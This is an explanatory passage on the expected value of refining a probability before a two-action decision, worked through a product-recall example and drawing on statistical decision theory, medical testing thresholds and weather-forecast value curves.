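Only a perfect test guarantees that the chance of changing the choice equals the chance that the choice was wrong, because it changes the choice exactly when the choice was wrong. The two chances are also equal for the 80% kit, but by coincidence. The kit has a 40% chance of stopping the firm from recalling a clean batch and a 10% chance of leading it to ship a contaminated one. For learning the rate, the chance of changing the choice is higher than the chance that the choice was wrong, because the firm would ship at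 a rate of 0.30 or 0.35 and some of those batches would be contaminated.

When the firm is already fairly sure, the chance that its choice is wrong can differ widely from the chance that a test changes that choice. At a probability of 0.90, the firm recalls the batch, with a 10% chance of being wrong. The 80% kit would clear the batch 26% of the time, but the probability would still be about 0.69, which is high enough to recall, so the kit has no chance of changing the choice. At 0.20, the firm ships, with a 20% chance of being wrong. The kit would flag the batch 32% of the time and raise the probability to 0.50, and the firm would switch to a recall, although half of those recalls would be of clean batches.

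For medical decisions, Riley and colleagues suggest looking at how much of the uncertainty about a patient's risk lies on each side of the treatment threshold. They say more information might be worth getting if the split is something like 60 to 40. The share on the opposite side from the current estimate equals the chance of changing the decision only if the doctor could learn the correct risk exactly. For the firm, two of the three possible rates are on the shipping side of 0.40, but a study of the cleaning logs that can end only at 0.45 or 0.55 has no chance of changing the decision.

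A high chance of a flip doesn't necessarily justify the work either, because the value of a flip depends on how far the estimate moves past the threshold. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* includes the result that any distribution of Q with mean p could come from some source of evidence. One possible source would be a kit that never flags a clean batch but misses just under two-thirds of contaminated ones. From a starting probability of 0.50, the kit would clear the batch about 83% of the time, lowering the probability to just below 0.40. The firm would very probably change its decision but gain almost nothing by doing so.

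## How is the expected value of refinement computed?

The value of a refinement depends on how often it would change the firm's choice and how much each change would save. Suppose a study is equally likely to leave the probability of contamination at 0.30 or 0.70. At 0.70 the firm recalls the batch, as it would have without the study, at a cost of 40. At 0.30 it ships the batch, at an expected cost of 30. The study therefore lowers the firm's expected cost from 40 to 35, so it is worth 5, or $5,000, before subtracting the study's own cost.

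The same method works for any refinement. The firm finds the best action for each possible value of the refined probability Q, averages those actions' expected payoffs, and subtracts the expected payoff of the action it would choose now. The firm can use a shortcut when it has only two actions.

### The general formula

At a refined probability of Q, the advantage of acting is (B + H)(Q − t). Suppose the present probability p is above the flip point t, so that without refinement the chooser would act. If Q turns out to be above t as well, the chooser acts as planned and gains nothing. If Q falls below t, the chooser switches to not acting, which is better by (B + H)(t − Q). The value of refinement is the average of these gains, with zeros for all the cases in which nothing changes:

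value = (B + H) × mean of max(t − Q, 0), when p is above t.

When p is below t, the chooser would not act without refinement and gains only if Q rises above t, so the signs swap:

value = (B + H) × mean of max(Q − t, 0), when p is below t.

For the study that leaves the probability at 0.30 or 0.70, max(t − Q, 0) is 0.10 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.05, and multiplying by the total stakes of 100 gives 5 again. On the graph of the best payoff at each probability, this is the vertical gap at 0.50 between the graph, which is at −40, and the straight line from −30 at 0.30 to −40 at 0.70, which is at −35.

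Anyone who forgets which formula applies can compute both means and use the smaller one. The mean of max(Q − t, 0) minus the mean of max(t − Q, 0) is always p − t, because the mean of Q is p. In the example, the two means are 0.15 and 0.05, which differ by 0.10. Wang (2026) proves a general version of this rule in *Revelation Control*, for deciding whether to train a machine-learning model on a trial basis before committing to a change.

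Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, derived the formula for any two actions whose payoffs are straight lines when plotted against an unknown quantity, such as a probability or the yield of a chemical process. They multiply the difference between the slopes of the two lines, which is B + H in the recall problem, by the average distance past the break-even point. Their method requires the chooser to work out, before seeing any data, how likely each possible future estimate is.

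### Stakes, chance and distance

The mean in the formula equals the chance that the choice flips multiplied by how far Q lies past t, on average, when it does. So

value = total stakes × chance of a flip × average distance past t when a flip occurs.

The study that ends at 0.30 or 0.70 has a 0.50 chance of flipping the choice, and Q is then 0.10 past the flip point, so the study is worth 100 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 5. Learning the factory's exact rate, which the engineers think is 0.30, 0.35 or 0.85, is also worth 5. It has a higher chance of flipping the choice, two in three, but Q is then only 0.075 past the flip point on average.

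Testing one other batch from the same factory has a 50% chance of lowering the probability to just under 0.38. That is only about 0.023 past the flip point, so the test is worth about 1.2. The study of the cleaning logs is worth nothing because it can only move the probability to 0.45 or 0.55, both above the flip point.

### When Q could be anywhere in a range

Often the firm can't list a few possible values of Q. Suppose it thinks Q is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70. A quarter of that range lies below 0.40, and the values in that quarter are on average 0.05 below 0.40. The value of refinement is therefore 100 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25. This is a quarter of the value of the study that ends at either 0.30 or 0.70, because most of the possible values are now closer to 0.50.

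A more realistic belief might come from past tests. Suppose the firm forgets the engineers' three rates and starts out thinking that every contamination rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It then tests eight earlier batches made under the same conditions and finds four contaminated. Its belief about the rate is now a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to the range from 0 to 1. This one, Beta(5,5), is a hump centred on 0.50. (Each number is one more than a count of batches, four contaminated and four clean.)

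If the firm could learn the rate exactly, Q would equal the rate. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the mean of max(t − Q, 0) for a beta distribution, using an example in which a factory must either accept a lot of parts or screen every piece. For Beta(5,5) it is

t × I(5,5) − p × I(6,5),

where I(a,b) is the chance that a quantity with a Beta(a,b) distribution is below t. Any spreadsheet can calculate these chances. At t = 0.40 they are 0.2666 and 0.1662, so the mean is 0.40 × 0.2666 − 0.50 × 0.1662, or about 0.0235, and learning the rate is worth about 2.35. The choice would flip 27% of the time, and Q would then be 0.088 below the flip point on average.

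The firm can't learn the rate exactly by testing a few more batches. If it tests n more and finds k contaminated, its new estimate will be (5 + k)/(10 + n). One clean batch would lower the estimate to 0.45 and two to 0.42, so one or two tests can't change the choice. Three clean batches would lower it to 0.38.

| Further batches tested | 1 or 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
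| Value | 0 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 2.35 |

Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a similar pattern for normally distributed measurements. When the evidence so far favours one action, a very small sample is unlikely to reverse the choice, so its value is close to zero. The value rises faster as the sample becomes large enough to plausibly reverse the choice, then levels off towards the value of learning the unknown quantity exactly.

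### A printed value that is too high

Checking the three factors separately also helps catch mistakes, including one in Raiffa and Schlaifer's book. In their example, an old drug cures exactly half of patients, and a new one has cured 22 of 49. The director of a clinic, who at first thought every cure rate equally likely, now estimates the new drug's rate at 0.45. He could return to the old drug now or first try the new one on 50 more patients. If N later patients will get whichever drug he chooses, the total stakes are N, since each extra percentage point in the cure rate is worth N/100 cures.

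According to the book, the trial is worth 0.0206N cures. But the chance that 50 more patients would raise the estimate above 0.50 is only about 16%. For the trial to be worth 0.0206N cures, the estimate would have to average about 0.63 in those cases. That would take around 41 cures in 50 patients, far too many to expect from a drug that has so far cured fewer than half of its patients.

The book's calculation swaps two multipliers, and its formula actually gives about 0.004N. The trial is expected to result in about 2.5 fewer cures among its 50 patients, because they will get a drug that looks slightly worse than the old one. With the correct value, the trial is therefore worth running only if there are more than about 600 later patients, while the printed figures imply that about 110 would be enough.

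### The normal formula

If Q has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the firm needs only the spread s to calculate the value. Let c = |p − t|/s, the distance from the present probability to the flip point measured in spreads. Then

value = (B + H) × s × [f(c) − cF(−c)],

where f is the height of the standard normal curve and F(−c) is the area under it to the left of −c.

This comes from measuring the estimate's movement towards t in spreads. The choice flips if the estimate moves more than c spreads, which has probability F(−c). If we count the movement as zero when the choice doesn't flip, its average is f(c). But the first c spreads of each movement that flips the choice only bring the estimate to the flip point, where changing the choice gains nothing. Subtracting c × F(−c) removes them, and multiplying by s converts spreads back into probability.

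With a spread of 0.10, the recall problem has c = 1, and the value is 100 × 0.10 × (0.2420 − 0.1587), or about 0.83. The refinement has a 16% chance of flipping the decision, and when it does, the refined probability is on average about 0.05 past the threshold.

The quantity in square brackets depends only on c, so a short table is enough for rough work.

| c | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
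| f(c) − cF(−c) | 0.399 | 0.198 | 0.083 | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.0004 |

Robert Schlaifer published the formula in his 1959 textbook *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions*, and Raiffa and Schlaifer printed a table of the bracketed quantity at the back of their 1961 book. The formula is still used, for example in *UpliftMem* (2026), which applies it to retrieving stored memories for an AI agent.

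*The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) gives an oil example that happens to have the same numbers as the recall, but in millions of dollars instead of thousands. A company thinks a well is worth $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and it can walk away at no cost. Knowing the well's true value before deciding would be worth $3.96 million to a company that cares only about the average payoff. The company can spend $2 million on a seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value.

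With a correlation of 0.5, the spread of the company's new estimate is half of $20 million, so c rises from 0.5 to 1. By Bickel's formula, the survey is then worth about $0.83 million, less than half its $2 million price. He therefore rejects two arguments for buying it. One is that the survey must be worthwhile because perfect information is worth much more than $2 million. The other is that the survey is half as good as perfect information, so it must be worth half as much, which is about its price. Bickel also calculates that a survey with a 25% higher correlation would be worth about 80% more, or $1.5 million.

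### How far to trust the normal formula

A normal distribution is unbounded, so it allows probabilities below 0 or above 1, but the chance of this is negligible when p is 0.50 and the spread is 0.10. A bigger concern is that the real distribution of Q may not be normal. The table compares the exact values in the recall problem with those from the normal formula for the same spread.

| Possible values of Q | Spread | Chance of a flip | Average distance past 0.40 | Exact value | Normal formula |
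|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Beta(5,5) | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 2.35 | 2.29 |
| 0.45 or 0.55 (cleaning logs) | 0.05 | 0 | None | 0 | 0.04 |
| About 0.38 or 0.62 (one other batch) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.17 | 1.45 |
| 0.30 or 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 3.96 |
| 0.30, 0.35 or 0.85 (the factory's rate) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.075 | 5 | 5.70 |
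| 0.20 or 0.80 (80% test kit) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 10 | 7.63 |

The normal formula is within 3% of the exact value for the two smooth beliefs. When Q can take only two or three values, the formula can be wrong by around a quarter in either direction, and it gives a small value for the cleaning logs when their true value is zero. These errors don't matter much in practice, because averaging over two or three values by hand is easy.

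Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, warn that the method can mislead when the normal assumption fails. They extended it to three options and applied it to data from a trial of three inhaler treatments in 449 patients with chronic lung disease. At one valuation of a year of healthy life, their method gave $1,019 as the value of removing all uncertainty about the best treatment. Repeatedly resampling the patients' data, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, gave $976. Across the valuations they tried, the two methods differed by about 3% on average. They note that averages over many patients tend to be close to normal; there is less reason to expect one firm's opinion about one batch to be.

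### Rain on a party

Poh and Horvitz used the general formula to calculate the expected value of further thought for their party host. He expects thinking more to lead him to a probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. At the mean, 0.4, he would hold the party indoors.

The action here is going indoors, which gains B = 0.67 if it rains. If it is sunny, it loses H = 0.43, because an indoor party is then worth 0.57 instead of 1. The total stakes are 1.10, and the flip point is 0.43/1.10, or about 0.391. Values from 0.3 to 0.391 make up about 45% of the range and are on average about 0.045 below the flip point. Refining the probability is therefore worth 1.10 × 0.4545 × 0.04545, or about 0.0227, on a scale where a sunny outdoor party is worth 1.

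The paper gives a flip point of 0.38 and a value of 0.0224. The value follows from the flip point, since a host who used 0.38 would stay indoors at probabilities between 0.38 and 0.391, where he should go out. The loss is tiny because the two locations are almost equally good at those probabilities. For the same reason, a small error in the flip point usually causes little loss.

Poh and Horvitz credit earlier work on valuing probability assessments, especially a 1985 dissertation by D. M. Logan. They calculate the net value of refinement by subtracting the cost of the time it takes and of any extra computing. If an hour of thinking about the weather costs the host more than 0.0227, he should skip it and hold the party indoors.

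### Where the belief about Q comes from

The host has to say what he might conclude before he has done the thinking. Poh and Horvitz suspect that experienced analysts, who have seen how much earlier estimates changed, can do this. To value the refinement of payoffs, they suggest asking people to estimate what figures they would give after thorough reflection. The same question can be asked about a probability. They also suggest that software could keep statistics on past refinements. At the time, they had not yet tested whether analysts' guesses were accurate.

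The normal formula requires the firm to guess only one number, the spread s. If the firm thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that a study will leave its estimate between 0.40 and 0.60, then s is about 0.10. The value of refinement is sensitive to this guess. In the recall problem, it is about $40 when s is 0.05, $830 when s is 0.10 and $2,300 when s is 0.15. A firm that is unsure of s should calculate the value for several spreads and check whether the results are all above or all below the cost of the study.

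The possible values of Q, weighted by their probabilities, must also average p. If the results the firm lists average 0.45 but its present estimate is 0.50, it needs to correct either the list or the estimate.

### What a test is worth

If a test's error rates are known, the firm can use them to calculate the possible values of Q and their chances instead of guessing. At a present probability of 0.50, the 80% kit clears the batch half the time. When it does, the probability falls to 0.20, which is 0.20 below the flip point. The kit is therefore worth 100 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 10.

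Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, reach the same kind of result by counting correct and mistaken test results. A firm that would otherwise recall its batch gains H = 40 whenever the kit clears a clean batch and loses B = 60 whenever it clears a contaminated one. Writing Se for the sensitivity and Sp for the specificity, the value when p is above t is

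(1 − p) × Sp × H − p × (1 − Se) × B.

At 0.50 this is 16 − 6 = 10. When p is below t, the firm would otherwise ship, so only a flag can change its choice. It gains B when the kit flags a contaminated batch and loses H when it flags a clean one:

p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H.

Böttcher and Felder found the second expression in an 1884 paper by C. S. Peirce on tornado forecasts. Peirce did not consider places where tornadoes are so likely that people would take precautions without a forecast, the case the first expression covers.

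For the 80% kit, the expressions simplify to 32 − 44p above the flip point and 56p − 8 below it.

| Present probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the kit | 0 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 14.4 | 10 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| After paying 2 for it | −2 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 12.4 | 8 | 3.6 | −0.8 | −2 |

The value is highest at the flip point, where the firm has no reason to prefer either action. At probabilities of 0.10 and 0.80, the expressions are negative because they assume the firm always acts on the kit's result. A sensible firm would ignore the result at those probabilities, so the table lists the kit's value as zero.

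### Testing thresholds

If the kit costs 2, it is worth buying only when its value is more than 2. Setting 56p − 8 equal to 2 gives a lower limit for p of 10/56, or about 0.18. Setting 32 − 44p equal to 2 gives an upper limit of 30/44, or about 0.68. Below 0.18 the firm should ship without testing, and above 0.68 it should recall without testing. In between, it should use the kit and follow the result.

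Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced these limits to medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), five years after publishing the rule for treating without a test. They call the lower limit the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them. Any harm a medical test does to the patient counts against it along with its price, so a riskier test is worth using over a narrower range. Raising the kit's price to 10 would narrow its range to between 0.32 and 0.50. The firm should never use the kit at a price above 14.4.

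If a test is free, its accuracy and the flip point are enough to set the range of probabilities in which a result could change the choice. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives the limits of this range from the treatment threshold and the test's two likelihood ratios. With the kit, the firm's range is 0.14 to 0.73.

Official guidelines can set testing thresholds without calculating them. In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology advised against testing for stable coronary artery disease when the probability of disease was below 15% or above 85%. Its task force reasoned that non-invasive tests are wrong about 15% of the time, so doctors would make fewer mistakes outside this range if they didn't test. Böttcher and Felder object that this reasoning ignores the cost and harm of testing. The reasoning also assumes that the harm of treating a healthy patient equals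 the benefit of treating a sick one.

With those assumptions, a sensitivity and specificity of 85% do give limits of 0.15 and 0.85. But for this disease, Böttcher and Felder assume that treating a sick patient does 1.9 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. With that ratio, the limits for the same free test fall to about 0.08 and 0.75. Doctors following the guideline would then fail to test some patients who should be tested, and would test others who should be treated without a test.

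### Using a second test

Now suppose the firm has two of the kits, each costing 2 to use, and their errors are independent. Starting from a probability of 0.50, it uses the first kit. If the kit flags the batch, the probability rises to 0.80, which is above the upper limit, so the firm recalls the batch without using the second. If the first kit clears the batch, the probability falls to 0.20, which is just inside the range. The second kit is then worth 3.2, which is more than its cost of 2, so the firm uses it.

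Since the firm uses the second kit only half the time, the plan is worth 10 + 1.6 = 11.6 and costs 3 on average, for a net gain of 8.6. The net gain from one kit alone is 8. Always using both kits would cost 4 and reduce the net gain to 7.6, because the second kit could not change the choice after a flag from the first.

The order of the tests also matters when their costs differ. Böttcher and Felder show that the order changes how often someone has to pay for the second test, though not the value of the combined information. In their heart disease example, an exercise test costs $100 and a more accurate CT scan of the arteries costs $394. For some patients with a very low treatment threshold, the best plan is to start with the exercise test and use the scan only if the result is negative.

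The limits of 0.18 and 0.68 assume that no other test will follow. At a probability of 0.75, a single kit is worthless, because even a clear result would leave the probability at about 0.43 and the firm would still recall. But at 0.43 a second kit would be worth about 13, and there is a 35% chance that the first kit gives the clear result that makes the second worth using. Allowing for the cost of both, starting to test at 0.75 is worth about 1.9 to a firm with two kits, although a firm with only one should recall without testing.

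## How does refinement compare with learning which state is true?

No refinement can be worth more than learning for certain which state holds. If a perfect test told the firm whether its batch was contaminated, the firm would recall a contaminated batch at a cost of $40,000 and ship a clean one at no cost. With a 0.50 probability of contamination, its expected cost would be $20,000. Without the test, it would recall the batch and pay $40,000, so the test is worth $20,000.

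A firm that would otherwise recall gains from the test only if the batch is clean. This has probability 1 − p, and the firm then saves H. A firm that would otherwise ship gains only if the batch is contaminated, which has probability p, and the gain is then B. Above the flip point (1 − p)H is the smaller of these two expected gains, and below it pB is, so

value of perfect information = the smaller of pB and (1 − p)H.

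As p rises, pB rises and (1 − p)H falls. The value of learning which state is true therefore peaks at the flip point, where the two are equal. The table compares this value with that of the 80% kit.

| Present probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 80% kit | 0 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 14.4 | 10 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
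| Kit's share | 0% | 27% | 49% | 60% | 50% | 35% | 10% | 0% |

The firm is most uncertain about the batch at 0.50, but a perfect test is worth most at 0.40.

The value of perfect information is a ceiling because a firm that uses the kit and then runs the perfect test makes the same choices as if it had run only the perfect test. The two plans therefore have the same total value, so the value of perfect information now equals the value of the kit plus the perfect test's expected value afterwards, which can't be negative. Starting from 0.50, that total is 20. The perfect test would be worth 8 after a flag and 12 after a clear result, or 10 on average, and the kit is worth the other 10. The same argument works for any refinement.

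The firm can calculate the ceiling without guessing where the refined probability might end up. If a consultant asks for 25 to study the batch, the firm can decline without hearing any details. If the consultant asks for 15, the firm needs to know more about the study before deciding.

### How much of the ceiling refinement reaches

At a probability of 0.50, most of the refinements described so far fall well short of 20.

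| Refinement | Value | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Study of the cleaning logs | 0 | 0% |
| Testing one other batch | 1.17 | 6% |
| Work that could end anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70 | 1.25 | 6% |
| Work that ends at 0.30 or 0.70 | 5 | 25% |
| Learning the factory's rate (0.30, 0.35 or 0.85) | 5 | 25% |
| 80% kit | 10 | 50% |

The party host described by Poh and Horvitz is in a similar position. A perfect forecast would be worth 0.258 to him, the smaller of 0.4 × 0.67 and 0.6 × 0.43. Thinking harder about the probability is worth 0.0227, about 9% as much.

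Comparing a reported value with the ceiling can also reveal arithmetic errors. Poh and Horvitz split rain into drizzle and downpour and report that working out the host's payoffs for each is worth 0.3008. But with their payoffs, a host who always knew the weather in advance would average 0.868, only 0.248 more than the 0.62 he can already expect. They give his average after the refinement as 0.9208, which looks like a slip for 0.6208, in which case the refinement is worth about 0.0008.

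The value of perfect information doesn't limit the value of finding a new option. If an engineer worked out how to sterilize the batch for 10, the firm would save 30 compared with a recall, which is more than a perfect test is worth. Poh and Horvitz report a proof that the limit does hold for what they call structural refinement, such as adding wind speed or a telephone weather service's report to the host's model.

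### What knowing the rate leaves unknown

A firm can improve its estimate of the factory's contamination rate, learn the exact rate, or learn whether this batch is contaminated. Howard shows that learning whether an event happens is worth at least as much as learning its definitive probability, because a firm that knows whether its batch is contaminated no longer needs the rate to decide what to do with that batch.

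The gap can be large. Suppose again that the firm first thought every rate equally likely and then found that four of eight batches were contaminated.

| What the firm learns | Value | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Results from 10 more batches | 0.95 | 5% |
| Results from 20 more batches | 1.45 | 7% |
| The exact rate | 2.35 | 12% |
| The state of its own batch | 20 | 100% |

Even if the firm tested other batches forever, it would get only 12% of the ceiling. Most of its uncertainty is about which kind of batch it has, given the rate, and testing other batches can't reduce that. The firm's uncertainty about the state, measured by p(1 − p), is 0.25, and learning the rate would remove only about 0.023 of it on average. A test of the batch itself doesn't have this limit, and a kit with 65% sensitivity and 65% specificity would be worth slightly more than knowing the rate exactly.

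The value of learning the rate depends on what the firm already knows about it. The earlier bet on heads had the same B and H as the recall, and could be made with either the untested coin or the one tossed a million times. Seeing the next toss in advance would be worth 20 with either coin. Learning the exact bias would be worth 8 with the untested coin, if every bias is equally likely, and practically nothing with the coin tossed a million times. It would be worth the full 20 only if the coin had to be two-headed or two-tailed, because the bias would then reveal the toss.

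The heart attack data used by Sadatsafavi and colleagues show the same gap. They suppose that doctors give a more aggressive treatment to patients whose risk of dying within 30 days is above 2%. At that threshold, treating a patient who would die counts as 1, and treating one who would survive counts as −1/49. The totals below are per 1,000 patients.

| Who gets the treatment | Net benefit | Gain over treating everyone |
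|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 47.8 | 0 |
| Patients above 2% according to the model | 48.4 | 0.6 |
| Patients above 2% according to the correct risks | 48.9 | 1.1 |
| Only those who would die | About 67 | About 19 |

The last row follows from the sample's 6.7% death rate. Knowing the correct risks would give about 6% of the gain from knowing who would die.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues call the 0.5 difference between the model and the correct risks the "expected value of perfect information". They define the correct risk as the average among patients with the same recorded characteristics, and note that a person's own risk also depends on things the model leaves out. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* similarly defines perfect information as learning all of a model's parameters exactly. Its example is a health policy that should go ahead if it is expected to prevent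 more than 500 strokes. That definition suits a policy for a whole population, because nobody needs to know which people would have had the strokes. For a single batch or patient, the value defined this way can be much lower than the value of knowing the state, so it is worth checking which one a study means.

### An imperfect survey of an oil well

Bickel compared the value of imperfect information with that of perfect information. In his oil example, knowing the well's true value would be worth $3.96 million. The seismic survey is worth about $0.83 million (Bickel gives $0.84 million), or 21% of that. The survey's correlation is 0.5, and it would need to be above 0.7 for the survey to be worth its $2 million price.

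His ratio comes from using the normal formula twice. Let c be the distance between the two options' expected payoffs, measured in standard deviations of the uncertain one, and let r be the correlation. For a company that cares only about average payoffs,

imperfect value ÷ perfect value = r × [f(c/r) − (c/r)F(−c/r)] ÷ [f(c) − cF(−c)],

with f and F as in the normal formula. For the well, c is 0.5. The amounts of money cancel, so the ratio depends only on c and r.

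With a correlation of 0.5, the survey would be worth half as much as perfect information only if the company were indifferent between drilling and walking away. People might also guess that it is worth a quarter as much, because the survey removes 25% (r²) of the variance in the well's value.

| Correlation | r² | Share when c = 0 | Share when c = 0.5 | Share when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 21% | 5% |
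| 0.8 | 64% | 80% | 65% | 49% |

In these columns, the option that looks better has a 50%, 69% and 84% chance of actually being better. Bickel found that once this chance is at least 73%, which corresponds to a c of about 0.612, imperfect information is worth less than r² times as much as perfect information, whatever the correlation r. For example, if perfect information is worth $4 million and one option has an 80% chance of being better, a survey with a correlation of 0.5 is worth less than $1 million.

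Bickel also suggests that the value of information is proportional to the square of its accuracy. This is only a rough rule. It implies that a 25% higher correlation would add 56% to the value of the survey, but in his own example the increase is about 80%.

### From an oil well to two states

The well's value can be any amount, while a batch is either contaminated or clean. The calculation used for the survey still applies to the batch, because both problems depend on how far an estimate might move past a break-even point. For the well, the estimate is its expected value in dollars, and each extra dollar of expected value makes drilling a dollar better. For the batch, the estimate is the refined probability, and multiplying its distance past the break-even point by the total stakes converts that distance into money.

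The mathematics of perfect information applies here only if "perfect" means knowing the factory's contamination rate, which can also take any value in a range. After four contaminated batches in eight, there is a 73% chance that the rate is above 0.40, which would make recalling the better policy. Testing 10 more batches would give an estimate whose squared correlation with the rate is 0.50. Under Bickel's rule, the tests should therefore be worth less than half as much as knowing the rate. The actual ratio is 0.95/2.35, or about 40%.

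The rule can fail when perfect information means knowing the state, because the probability then jumps to 0 or 1 instead of following a bell curve. At a probability of 0.25, shipping has a 75% chance of being the better choice. The squared correlation between the 80% kit's result and the state is about 0.30, but the kit is worth 6, which is 40% of the 15 that perfect information is worth. The most that information can be worth for a single batch is the smaller of pB and (1 − p)H.

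### The value curve for weather forecasts

Meteorologists often report the value of a forecast as a share of the ceiling. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a scale on which an imaginary oracle that always forecasts correctly scores 1. Someone who knows only how often the bad weather occurs, known as its base rate, can do no better than always protect or never protect. The cheaper of these two policies scores 0. The score of any other forecast, its relative value, is

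(cost without the forecast − cost with it) ÷ (cost without the forecast − cost with a perfect one).

The value curve plots this score against the user's cost-loss ratio, C/L. Multiplying the score by what a perfect forecast would save gives the value in money.

*Forecast verification*, a guide from the meteorological working group JWGFVR, includes 365 yes-or-no rain forecasts that can serve as an example. Rain fell on 105 of the 365 occasions, a base rate of 0.288. The forecasts predicted rain on 82 of those 105 occasions (a hit rate of 0.78) and on 38 of the 260 dry ones (a false alarm rate of 0.15). Suppose that each rainfall costs an unprotected user 100.

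| C/L | Cheaper fixed policy | Following the forecasts | Perfect forecasts | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,825 | 2,900 | 525 | −0.83 |
| 0.10 | 3,650 | 3,500 | 1,050 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 7,300 | 4,700 | 2,100 | 0.50 |
| 0.288 | 10,500 | 5,752 | 3,021 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 10,500 | 7,100 | 4,200 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 10,500 | 9,500 | 6,300 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | 10,500 | 10,700 | 7,350 | −0.06 |

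For example, a user whose protection costs 40 pays for it 120 times, or 4,800 in all, and loses 2,300 in the 23 cases of rain that the forecasts missed, for a total of 7,100. Never protecting would cost 10,500 and perfect forecasts would reduce that to 4,200, so the actual forecasts save the user 3,400 of a possible 6,300.

The curve peaks where C/L equals the base rate, and Richardson shows that its height there is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. This follows because the value of a test to someone who would otherwise not act is the hit rate times pB, minus the false alarm rate times (1 − p)H. At the flip point, pB and (1 − p)H both equal the ceiling, so dividing the test's value by the ceiling leaves 0.78 − 0.15 = 0.63. For the 80% kit, the same subtraction gives 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, which is its share of the ceiling at a probability of 0.40.

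The forecasts are useful to anyone whose C/L is between 0.094 and 0.683, the probabilities of rain after a forecast of "no rain" and "rain" respectively. Users outside this range do better by ignoring the forecasts, which are then worth zero rather than the negative figures in the table.

Medical statisticians use the same curve and call it relative utility. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* gives the formula in terms of sensitivity and specificity, with the share of patients who have the disease in place of the base rate.

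Palmer and Richardson plotted the curve for summer rain in Europe in 2014, comparing a single detailed forecast with an ensemble, which runs a weather model many times to estimate a probability. The ensemble was worth more at every cost-loss ratio, and the single forecast was worth nothing to users with very high or very low ratios. Each user of the ensemble could act at their own threshold.

A single score for a forecast can hide how much its value varies between users. Richardson's example uses forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happens about 2% of the time. Their relative value peaked at about 0.6, but their Brier skill score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts, was only 0.06. Richardson explains that this score equals the share of the possible savings that users would get in total if their cost-loss ratios were spread evenly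 from 0 to 1. Few of those users would have a ratio near 0.02.

If the kit's probabilities are well calibrated, its Brier skill score equals the share of uncertainty that the refinement removes, s²/[p(1 − p)]. At a probability of 0.50, this is 0.09/0.25, or 36%. The kit is worth 50% of the ceiling to this firm because the firm's flip point of 0.40 is close to its present probability. A firm with a flip point of 0.10 would gain nothing from the same kit.

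Published curves for probability forecasts can overstate what users will gain. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value* points out that these curves show potential value, which assumes that each user acts at the best possible threshold. In practice, users have to choose the threshold from past forecasts, and they will gain less if they have too few of those or if conditions have changed since.

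## Why is the value often small?

Suppose the firm commissions a study that it expects to move its probability of contamination up or down by about 0.10. That is a large change to an estimate of 0.50, but by the normal formula the study is worth only about $830, less than 1% of the total stakes of $100,000. The value is small because the stakes are multiplied by both the 16% chance of a flip and the average distance past the flip point, which is only 0.05.

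### How quickly the value falls with distance

The study would be worth more if the firm's probability were closer to 0.40. In the table, only that probability changes, and the spread stays at 0.10. As before, c is the distance to the flip point divided by the spread.

| Present probability | c | f(c) − cF(−c) | Chance of a flip | Average distance past 0.40 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.399 | 50% | 0.080 | $3,990 |
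| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.198 | 31% | 0.064 | $1,980 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.083 | 16% | 0.053 | $830 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0.0085 | 2.3% | 0.037 | $85 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.0004 | 0.1% | 0.028 | $4 |

Between 0.40 and 0.60, the chance of a flip falls by a factor of 22. When a flip does happen, the estimate also moves only about half as far past the flip point, so the value falls by a factor of 47.

A weaker study also lowers the value, because the same distance is larger relative to a smaller spread. For the firm at 0.50, halving the spread to 0.05 raises c from 1 to 2 and removes 95% of the value.

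### Most flips save very little

If the study leaves the probability at 0.39, the firm ships the batch at an average cost of 39 instead of recalling it for 40, which saves 1. It would save 10 if the probability fell to 0.30 and 40 if it fell to 0, but large movements are usually much less likely than small ones. In the normal case, with a present probability of 0.50 and a spread of 0.10, 58% of flips leave the probability between 0.35 and 0.40, where switching saves at most 5.

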